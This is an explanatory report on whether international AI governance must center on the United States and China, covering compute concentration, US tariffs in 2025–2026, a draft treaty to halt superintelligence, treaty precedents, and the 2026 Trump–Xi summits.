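# Does international AI governance have to be built around the United States and China, and what do trade disputes do to alliances?

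## The two questions and the background they need

International AI governance is the attempt by governments to coordinate their rules for building and using artificial intelligence. It includes treaties, technical standards, summit declarations and joint work between government laboratories, and most of it is voluntary. Companies in the United States and China build almost all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The two governments treat each other as rivals in AI.

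Many proposals for international rules therefore start with a deal between Washington and Beijing, on the reasoning that rules constrain very little if they do not apply where developers train the models. The first of the two questions here is whether rules for AI can work without an agreement between the two governments. The answer depends heavily on what "work" means. In a strict sense, a rule works if it changes what the leading developers build or release. In a looser sense, it works if it changes what reaches a country's own users, which it can easily do without changing what those developers build or release.

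The other question is whether trade conflict changes whom other countries side with. "Siding" can mean the coalition a government joins, the rules it adopts or the suppliers it picks. Since 2025 the United States has put new tariffs (taxes on imports) on almost every country, allies included. A common claim is that these tariffs split American alliances and push countries toward Chinese technology, but the first could happen without the second. A government that loses faith in Washington may still buy nothing from China. It may build its own systems, or buy from a middle power (a country other than the two giants with economic or diplomatic weight, with the European Union counting as one). Or it may hedge, keeping ties with both powers so that it doesn't depend fully on either. A country can also mix suppliers, for example by running Chinese models on American chips, because AI depends on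 a stack of layers, from minerals, chips and data centres up to models and applications.

### What countries would coordinate

Proposals mostly concern safety testing, technical standards, incident reporting and limits on development.

A United Nations panel of 40 experts found that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the data developers choose to share (*Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, 2026). Some governments have AI safety institutes, which test models and develop ways to measure their risks. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals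 a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Most countries lack the expertise to do anything similar, so they would gain from shared results. They also have reason to want a say in the tests, because the UN panel noted that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English.

Technical standards are common definitions and methods, such as what counts as a high-risk system or how to mark an AI-generated image. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, describes a Costa Rican suggestion for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. That would mean shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages.

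Incident reporting means telling a regulator, or other governments, when an AI system has caused serious harm. The EU will require it from providers of high-risk systems, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of incidents. Reporting is less effective for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their makers cannot see how people use them or switch them off later.

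Limits on development could be a cap on the computing power that goes into a model, a compulsory licence before training, or a halt to some line of research. US federal policy currently leans against such limits. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licence.

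Some of these four things lose much more of their value than others when a large country stays out. Twenty governments that share test results are better informed for it, whether or not China takes part. A cap on computing power loses more, because developers outside it can keep going and those inside know this.

### Where the computing power is

The case for starting with the United States and China is that AI development is concentrated there. According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. In the same year, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and institutions elsewhere 13. Private firms made 91% of these models, so even in the two leading countries, companies make many of the decisions that rules would try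 to govern.

These figures cover only known machines, which the panel sorted by location. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, also puts the American share at about 75%, but the two estimates may well draw on the same data, so the match is weak confirmation. Computing power is also an imperfect guide to output, since China had a fifth of the American computing power in this count but produced more than half as many notable models.

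The supply chain looks different from the finished machines. The panel lists three firms that each supply at least 80% of the world market at their step: ASML for the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC for making leading-edge chips, and Nvidia for designing AI chips. Nvidia is American, but ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese. So two of these bottlenecks lie outside both powers, which gives a few smaller players some bargaining power, at least in principle.

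Most countries have no such leverage. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

### Three routes to common rules

One route is for the United States and China to reach an agreement first and let other countries join later. Their governments have authority over the sites of nine-tenths of the computing power in the panel's count, so an agreement between them could cover most frontier training. But the two governments have unusually little reason to trust each other, and they may agree on little of substance. They would also be negotiating over AI alongside their other disputes. In the fall of 2025 they paused some tariffs and some export controls in the same truce, and an AI agreement that was part of such a package could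 collapse with it. Other countries would also get terms they had no part in writing.

Another route is for the United States and its allies to agree on tests and standards among themselves, then use their hold on chips and computing power to draw others in, with China joining late or never. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large rich democracies, is one natural home for this. At its June 2026 summit in Évian, leaders had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies, and the AI talks covered supply chains, infrastructure and the sharing of incidents. Yet Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own reporting framework for AI. Washington also leads Pax Silica, a coalition on AI and chip supply chains, while China has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). If countries sorted themselves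 into two such camps, with separate technology, standards and institutions, there would be a bipolar split. An allies-first route needs partners who trust Washington, so the question about tariffs bears on the question about rules.

The remaining route is for other countries to act first. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, open to all 193 member states. The United States took part only at working level. The consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions and showed disagreement about the Dialogue's purpose. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Chatham House supports the process, which it says cannot place binding constraints on the United States or China but can help other countries make their rules compatible.

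Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, is more hopeful, and argues that the focus on two powers obscures a good deal of cooperation. Turbov's project analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, the G20, NATO, the African Union and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN. The project team expected fragmentation but found that bodies with very different members had arrived at similar priorities, such as accountability for algorithms and data protection, by different methods. Turbov concludes that policymakers need not wait for a grand bargain. The finding is useful, but it supports this route less than it seems to, because policy documents record what institutions want, and shared priorities may not change what AI companies decide. Most of the bodies also have the United States, China or both as members. Of those Turbov names, only ASEAN and the African Union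 show what countries do without either power.

### Tariffs and export controls

Tariffs tax imports, while export controls restrict exports. News reports often conflate the two because governments use both to pressure other countries and offer concessions on one in exchange for concessions on the other.

A tariff is a tax on imports. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, explains in *Donald Trump's executive orders and actions on trade and tariffs, 2025-2026* that the importing company pays it and may then raise its prices or get the foreign manufacturer to lower theirs. An export control is a government rule that requires a licence before a technology may be sold or made available abroad.

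A US tariff on India makes Indian goods more expensive in America. It does not raise the price of American chips in Mumbai or stop anyone there from using an American model, but an export control can. If a country turns to Chinese AI after the US denies it chips, export controls explain the change better than tariffs do, even if both took effect in the same year.

### US tariffs from April 2025 to December 2026

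The table gives the main steps. The rates on Chinese goods come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026). They are rough averages that leave out exemptions and tariffs on particular industries.

| Date | What changed | Average US rate on Chinese goods |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | "Reciprocal" tariffs on almost all partners, under emergency powers; rapid escalation with China | 73%, then 164% |
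| May 2025 | The United States and China cut their reciprocal rates to 10% for 90 days | 49% |
| November 2025 | The two extend the truce for a year | 39% |
| February 2026 | The Supreme Court rules against the emergency tariffs; a 10% stopgap follows | 34% |
| July 2026 | The stopgap expires; tariffs of 10% or 12.5% on 60 economies begin | 36.5% |
| November 2026 | Washington proposes further tariffs on 14 economies | No change yet |

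The main legal basis for the 2025 tariffs was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that gives the president wide powers in a national emergency. Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He then imposed a baseline tariff of 10% on all trading partners, up to 25% on Canada and Mexico, and up to 145% on some Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

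On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The law lets a president "regulate" imports. As the law firm Paul, Weiss explained in *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the Court treated this power as separate from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

The administration then rebuilt the tariffs on other laws. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 carried the 10% stopgap for 150 days. Section 301 of the same act has no such time limit, but it requires an investigation and a finding that a foreign practice is unfair and burdens American commerce. On July 23, 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative, USTR (2026), used it against 60 economies for failing to ban imports made with forced labour. Those duties are the general layer now in force:

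- 10% on 17 economies that ban such imports, have promised to in a trade agreement, or have a partial ban. Canada, India, Malaysia, Mexico and the United Kingdom are among them.
- 10% or 12.5%, minus the ordinary customs duty, on the EU, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan.
- 12.5% on the rest, including China.

Tariffs on particular industries fall under another law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which concerns national security. The Court's ruling did not affect them. They include 50% on many steel, aluminium and copper products, with lower ceilings on some goods for partners that have struck deals. The relevant one for AI is a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, in force since January 15, 2026, though the law firm Wiley's *Tariff Tracker* (2026) lists exceptions for chips that go into data centres, research or startups. Canada and Brazil also face their own extra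 duties.

Overall, the tariffs are now lower than the 2025 headlines suggest. BusinessToday's *US Effective Tariff Rate Falls To 7.4% On Latest Tariffs* (2026) cites the ratings agency Fitch's estimate that the effective rate on all US imports fell from 9.4% to 7.4% with the July switch. Half of that drop came from newer data on what Americans import and from where, rather than from policy.

It may rise again. On November 25, 2026, USTR (2026) found that 14 economies burden American commerce through excess manufacturing capacity. The proposed tariffs would be capped at 35% for Vietnam, 25% for India, 20% for China and Singapore, 18% for five other Asian economies, and 15% for the EU, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). None of these tariffs is in force, and the comment period runs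 until January 5, 2027. A coalition of small businesses has also asked the US Court of International Trade to find the July duties unlawful, Law360 reported in *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court*.

### How a tariff could change a partner's technology

It is nearly impossible to test the tariffs' effect by comparing countries they hit with countries they spared, because the July duties cover the sources of 99.4% of US imports, according to a USTR figure cited in EY's *USTR takes final action imposing tariffs on 60 trading partners* (2026). The rate, the timing and the goods covered do vary between countries. Electronics and semiconductors largely escape the duties, according to Fitch, so any effect on a partner's choice of AI must be indirect. There may be no effect at all. A ministry might pick a Chinese open-weight model because it is cheap and easy to adapt,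 and would have picked it without the tariffs.

If tariffs do matter, there are at least four ways it could happen, and they predict different things.

With **bargaining leverage**, Washington threatens a high rate and offers a lower one in exchange for concessions. Under the November proposals, Vietnam's ceiling would drop from 35% to 20%, India's from 25% to 17% and Singapore's from 20% to 10% if each concludes a trade agreement. A concession might be a promise to buy American chips, drop a digital regulation or keep Chinese equipment out of a network. If leverage works, countries should move toward the United States close to deadlines, especially if they sell a large share of their exports there, and concessions should weaken when the threat does. The Supreme Court ruling helps test this because it suddenly removed much of the threat. The budget watchdog CRFB estimated in *Section 301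 & 338 Tariffs Replace Less Than 60% of Lost IEEPA Revenue* that the new tariffs only partly replace the lost revenue. A partner that had conceded purely under pressure had good reason to stall or reopen its deal after February 2026.

**Loss of trust** means that the partner concludes the United States is unreliable and cuts its dependence on American suppliers in particular. If so, the change should outlast the tariff and spread to things no tariff touches, such as cloud services and AI models. Officials should talk about reliability more than price, often in terms of digital sovereignty, a state's ability to control the digital systems it relies on. The effect should be strongest among close allies, who expected better treatment. This explanation does not predict a turn to China unless no third supplier is available. Successful leverage and lost trust would look like opposites in the short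 run, but the first can lead to the second, as when a government signs the purchase deal it was pressed into and then starts planning never to be so exposed again. Because an export control or a sudden cut-off can destroy trust just as well, a case counts as evidence about tariffs only if the tariffs came first or officials cite them.

**A general search for other suppliers** needs no grievance against Washington. A government sees that any large supplier can change its terms suddenly and decides to spread the risk. China also gave governments reason to do this when it restricted rare earth exports during the April 2025 escalation. If this is the motive, governments should buy a smaller share from both powers, sign trade deals with third countries, and take an interest in open-weight models of any origin, since the maker cannot revoke access to them. Dependence on China helps distinguish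 this motive from lost trust in Washington. A country that is spreading its risks will reduce that dependence or at least stop it from growing, while one that has only fallen out with Washington may not.

**Diverted Chinese goods.** High US tariffs on China leave Chinese manufacturers with goods they can no longer sell in America, so they sell them elsewhere for less. This effect depends on the US tariff on China, and the US tariff on the partner country hardly matters. Partners' purchases should rise most after the steepest US rates on China, those of spring 2025, and should rise even in countries that faced low US tariffs. The increase should appear in physical goods such as phones, servers and cars. Open-weight models are already free to download, so a surge in the use of Chinese models would need some other explanation. Buying at a discount doesn't imply any political shift either. Local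 manufacturers may well demand protection, and a government that buys cheap Chinese servers could still put tariffs on Chinese cars.

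## A draft treaty led by the United States and China

The most detailed proposal for starting with the United States and China is a draft treaty from November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. The institute considers superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) a likely cause of human extinction if companies build it with today's methods. The agreement would halt progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades.

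Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. The draft is still useful because a treaty has to specify who votes, who inspects and what happens to countries that refuse, which most proposals for a US–China deal leave open.

### How the agreement would work

The United States and China would be the first two members of an Executive Council, which sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of a technical body. Any new measure needs the consent of both, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the head of that body can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Other countries join as ordinary parties, and the Council may later admit some of them as members. Amendments take effect as soon as the Council agrees on them, so an ordinary party could be bound by a rule it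 never voted on.

The main limit is on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, even in a third country such as Brazil. Smaller runs would not be controlled. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about three times the limit.

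To enforce this, governments must know where the chips are. The draft measures them in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. Within 120 days, owners of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to place it in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴.

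That margin shrinks as methods improve. By the estimate the paper uses, the operations needed for a given level of capability have fallen by a factor of three each year. After two more years at that rate, the same capability would need a ninth of the operations, and the same 16 chips could complete them in under three months. The draft therefore also bans research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, but exempts narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

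To verify compliance, authorities would trace chip sales, monitor power consumption, examine satellite images, interview researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Inspectors and cameras would stay in the declared data centres. The United States and China would each also run their own checks, and the technical body would have to share everything it learns with them.

A party that suspects another of hiding a site can request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections per country each year. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this clause, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The draft is therefore weakest where the two powers most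 need to check each other, and they would have to rely on spying instead.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-member states, though those states could still rent monitored computing power inside member states. If any state, member or not, moved toward superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and visa bans, then sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters during that time.

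### The argument that both powers are necessary

The argument for including both countries can be put in four steps:

1. A cap on training constrains only the developers who obey it.
2. A capable developer outside the cap keeps going and eventually passes those inside. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone would buy around six months before a Chinese company caught up.
3. Developers and governments inside the cap can foresee this, so they have less reason to obey.
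4. A cap therefore has to bind everyone who could soon reach the frontier, and most of those developers are American or Chinese.

The United States hosts 75% of known AI computing power, China hosts 15% and the rest of the world hosts 10%. These shares give a rough measure of how much each coalition would cover.

| Countries under the cap | Share covered | Share outside |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | 90% | 10% |
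| Everyone except China | 85% | 15% |
| The United States alone | 75% | 25% |
| Everyone except the United States | 25% | 75% |
| Everyone except both | 10% | 90% |

On these numbers, the case for including the United States is overwhelming. The case for China is much closer, because a coalition of every country except China would cover almost as much as the United States and China do together. China is still hard to leave out because a single government has authority over its 15%, and its companies already train models near the frontier. The 10% in the rest of the world is scattered across many countries, few of which have companies training such models.

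### What the sum leaves out

These figures count machines by location. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that location doesn't show who owns or uses a machine, since many serve cloud customers elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts by owner instead in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025, five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese companies just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate the smuggled stock at between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, too few to close the gap with the United States but more than enough for a secret project.

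Ownership also gives Washington some authority beyond its borders. Epoch AI lists planned sites in Saudi Arabia, South Korea, France and India, and a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that an Emirati company would run with American partners. Applying a cap there would need cooperation from both the Emirati government, which controls the land and the power supply, and Washington, which can license the chips.

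The shares may move, though forecasts disagree about the direction. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead fragile because power grids, permits and local opposition are holding back construction. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), which measures electrical capacity, projects that the American share will rise from 67% in 2024 to 73% in 2030, when China would have only about 5%, for a combined 78%. The study covers only AI facilities that its method could identify, and it may well miss more in China than in the United States.

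Open-weight models both limit and extend the effect of a training cap. Once a developer has published a model, a cap can't withdraw it, and a country with hardly any data centres can run it. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, many of them open. The draft leaves these models available but limits further training on them to 10²³ operations. But users everywhere depend on a few developers for new open models. If Chinese companies stopped training larger ones, people in a hundred other countries would stop getting them too, a much bigger effect than China's 15% suggests.

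The sum also gives almost no weight to other countries in the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, where ASML makes lithography machines, and Taiwan, where TSMC makes chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a market dominated by two or three companies, including South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that China's Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

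The draft's system for tracking new chips would fail unless inspectors could enter factories in these places. Taiwan is difficult to include because Beijing claims it as Chinese territory and would be unlikely to accept it as an equal party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it accepts international inspectors through a separate arrangement that involves the United States.

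### Necessary, sufficient or a good place to start

People who say that AI governance must be built around the United States and China may mean that it needs both countries, that the two together are enough, or that talks should begin with them. The evidence for these claims differs a lot.

A strict cap on training requires both powers to comply, but they don't both have to sign the treaty or write it. American export controls already limit how much Chinese companies can train without Beijing's consent, though companies can partly evade them through smuggling and cloud rental. The argument that both powers are needed is also much weaker for shared test results or common technical terms than for a cap.

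A deal between the United States and China alone would not be sufficient. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts global AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. A cluster of 100,000, or 0.6% of that, would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. The 10% of capacity outside a two-power deal is enough for many such clusters. Scher and colleagues expect that a US–China halt without wider enforcement would last a couple of years before the next country caught up. Their argument for including China therefore applies in time to France, the Emirates or anyone else with enough chips.

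An agreement may need both the United States and China, but that doesn't settle whether talks should begin with them. Two older treaties, on nuclear weapons and on the ozone layer, offer some evidence about the order in which to negotiate.

### How two earlier treaties widened their membership

On August 24, 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva. The United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters*, a yearbook chapter on that year's talks, records that the article on inspections was blank because the two had not agreed on one. According to an official history released by the U.S. Department of State, they disagreed partly over how the International Atomic Energy Agency would relate to Euratom, the European nuclear body that owned the fissile material. That August, the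 two governments began discussing compromises informally with Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

So the two powers led, but smaller countries were involved before the text was complete. In *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, US President Johnson (1967) also offered it as a draft for all governments to consider and for the conference to negotiate.

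Other delegations then asked for changes. Mexico wanted the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate on disarmament moved from the preamble to the binding text. Sweden wanted inspections to extend gradually to the nuclear powers' civilian facilities. Britain suggested holding a conference after five years to check whether the treaty was achieving its purposes. The final treaty includes a binding article on disarmament talks and provides for review conferences, but its inspection duty covers only states without nuclear weapons. In June 1968 the UN General Assembly endorsed it by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The voting record published by the IAEA lists France, India and Brazil among those abstaining. The treaty now has 191 parties, although India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining and North Korea left.

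This is a good precedent for the procedure, in which two rivals submit matching drafts, other countries propose amendments, and many countries join, but a poor one for the bargain. In 1967 the superpowers both wanted other countries to give up the option of nuclear weapons while keeping it for themselves, which made a joint draft much easier. The AI draft would instead require the United States and China to stop what their own companies are doing.

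The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, instead restricted trade with countries that did not join. Under the original text of UNEP's *Article 4*, parties had one year from the protocol's entry into force to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. From 1993, developing countries with low consumption of the chemicals could not export them to non-parties. Parties were also to ban imports of listed products that contained the chemicals, and to discourage the export of technology for making the chemicals. A country that sold refrigerants or refrigerators abroad therefore had a practical reason to join, regardless of its views on ozone. An exception allowed imports from a non-party if the parties found that it was complying fully with the limits. A similar exception in an AI treaty could help with a place like Taiwan, which cannot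 easily sign.

The protocol also shows how a treaty can require the participation of necessary countries without naming them. According to the treaty database of the NUS Centre for International Law, the protocol needed at least 11 ratifications, from parties with at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption, before it could take effect. Countries could sign in any order and took on no duties until enough others had joined.

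A similar two-thirds rule for AI computing power would give the United States a veto, since the rest of the world has only 25%. China would not have a veto, because the United States and ten other countries could bring the agreement into force without it. To give both countries a veto, negotiators would have to set the threshold above 85%.

The trade ban carries over only partly to AI. Chips are physical goods made in a few factories, so parties could control trade in them much as they did with refrigerants. But customs officers can't stop people from downloading open-weight models from abroad.

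### Why penalties on members are different

The economist William Nordhaus generalized this logic in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Countries gain from other countries' emissions cuts whether or not they make their own, so they are tempted to free-ride. Nordhaus proposed a club whose members adopt a common carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, large coalitions broke up without the tariff, but a fairly low tariff could hold a large club together if the carbon price was not too high.

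For example, suppose a country loses 4 units by obeying an AI limit and gains 1 unit of safety from its own restraint. It benefits from other countries' restraint whether or not it obeys, so that benefit doesn't affect its choice.

| Policy of the coalition | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | −3 | Stay out |
| Penalty of 5 on outsiders | −5 | −3 | Join |
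| Penalty of 5 on outsiders and members alike | −5 | −8 | Stay out |

In this example, the penalty works only if the coalition treats outsiders more than 3 units worse than members. If the leading member imposes a tariff for other reasons and it costs fellow members 1 unit, they will stay. If it costs them more than 2, they do better by leaving, even though outsiders still face the full penalty of 5.

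The US tariffs since 2025 apply to allies such as Canada and Britain as well as to China, whatever a country's AI rules are. Unlike this kind of club tariff, they give countries no reason to join an American-led AI agreement, and they use up some of the goodwill and economic slack that joining would require.

The model also assumes that outsiders can't do much harm in return. That is reasonable for a small country that needs chips, but China can restrict rare earths, as it did in April 2025. A US-led club could probably bring in many mid-sized countries by threatening to withhold chips. Using the same threat to force China in would be far riskier, which is a reasonable argument for negotiating with China early.

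### Smaller deals between the two governments

The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI after their presidents met in May 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the dialogue to stay very modest. Technical experts would meet regularly to compare how they test whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how they reduce those risks. The two sides would not trade concessions. They would not discuss chip export controls, Chinese access to American models or China's policy on open models. MacCarthy and Schonander also stress who attends, because at a 2024 meeting in Geneva the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese delegation included political officials, and the talks drifted to trade.

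They take the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each government does what it considers sensible for its own reasons and tells the other. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Other American experts hope for more. The industry analyst Paul Triolo proposes a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on issues such as AI-run cyber operations and model theft. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would seek agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

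A deal could also bind the two sides unequally. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war if development continues. Under the resulting agreement, China mostly checks that the United States slows down, since that is where the chips are. In return for its consent, China might get older American models or a share of the economic gains. The scenario illustrates that the side with less computing power has less to inspect and may have more to gain from a freeze.

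The modest dialogue is by far the easiest of these to arrange, and it could improve testing in both countries. But it isn't a rule in the strict sense, because no developer would have to change what it builds.

### Verification, legitimacy and distrust

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find hidden data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification methods, traces that number to a single analysis and does not explain how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Even if the number is right, a hidden cluster just below it could reach the 10²⁴ ceiling in a little over a day.

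The reply is that satellites are only one of about ten ways to detect a secret programme, which has to buy chips, draw power and employ people for years, any of whom might talk. This argument is fairly persuasive for a large, continuing effort, but much less so for a single training run or a small research group. Research bans are harder still to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that governments could misuse the checks and that published methods could help evaders. Scher and colleagues wrote that checking how people use existing models was easier because the models of August 2025 did not obviously speed up AI research, an assumption that now looks much weaker.

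The draft's legitimacy is open to objection because two governments would rule on behalf of everyone. They would control amendments, approve mid-sized training runs in other countries and authorize attacks on states that never signed. Scher and colleagues answer that these two already hold power over AI, that a small council can act quickly, and that its membership can grow. They add that other parties would gain security and access to chips. Speed is a fair reason to let a few people decide on an urgent inspection, but amendments are rarely that urgent, so it doesn't explain why other parties get no vote on them. The nuclear negotiations of 1967 are a precedent against the draft's approach, because smaller states won changes before they signed. The right to attack is also legally doubtful, because the draft relies on self-defence under the UN Charter and many lawyers reject force against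 a threat that is not yet imminent.

Distrust would remain even if inspections worked well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the two countries to pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. If both keep adding chips during the pause, a secret project would need less and less time to reach the paused frontier, so a pause that is safe in its first year may be unsafe by its fourth. The 2025 draft partly addresses this problem by letting its Executive Council cap chip production to prevent this. The draft also mentions possible switches that would let each country shut down the other's clusters.

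Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines a similar cap signed by China and the members of NATO, and assumes that no such switches exist. Countries would then comply mainly because cheating would damage their reputations. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal instead of the draft's twelve, because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, and signatories may need to respond to a rival outside the agreement. A shorter notice period makes the agreement safer to join but also easier to leave.

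The United States could make some promises alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might reassure rivals about its use of powerful AI. It finds that countries still lack the technical means to prove such claims to each other, and that some commitments could help adversaries coerce the United States.

A final way to deal with distrust is to move slowly. Scher and colleagues sketch a path that begins with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Secure lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs would come next, followed by binding limits. They offer this as one possible path and don't recommend it. A government that takes the early steps loses little if the other side breaks its word, so both might take them. For the same reason, taking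 them would be weak evidence that either government would ever let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

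## Three Trump–Xi summits in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The two governments have agreed in writing to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. American officials have also described broader agreements, on guardrails and on military AI, but only orally.

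The two governments published separate accounts of the summits. If a promise appears in both, both sides have at least accepted it in public, and it is much harder to drop than one that a single official mentioned to reporters.

### Beijing, May 14–15

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit is mostly about trade and does not mention AI. The two presidents created a Board of Trade, to manage trade in non-sensitive goods, and a Board of Investment. China approved the purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028. It also promised to address American concerns about shortages of rare earths, metals needed to make magnets and electronics.

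The talks touched only lightly on AI, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS notes that neither government's account explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), from the consultancy The Asia Group, found that the accounts differed on commercial details and on the next steps on rare earth export controls. It also notes that the White House had adopted Xi's phrase "constructive strategic stability" for the relationship.

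The plan for an AI dialogue emerged after the summit. By July, officials were preparing for talks in September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Agreeing on terms would be a small step, but any later limit would need a shared definition to cover the same models in both countries.

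### Washington, September 23–25

On September 20, four days before the presidents met, Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that negotiators kept chip export controls out of these talks and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Within a week, both governments announced the alert channel.

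The American and Chinese written accounts of the AI items are nearly identical. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list. Both include a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a bilateral channel for incidents. The American text gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026", and the Chinese text gives it as "in November 2026".

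The two sides also use different names for the technology. The White House said the presidents had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese list still uses "AI". In the American documents, SI means AI in general, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" isn't necessarily about the smarter-than-human systems that the draft treaty would prohibit.

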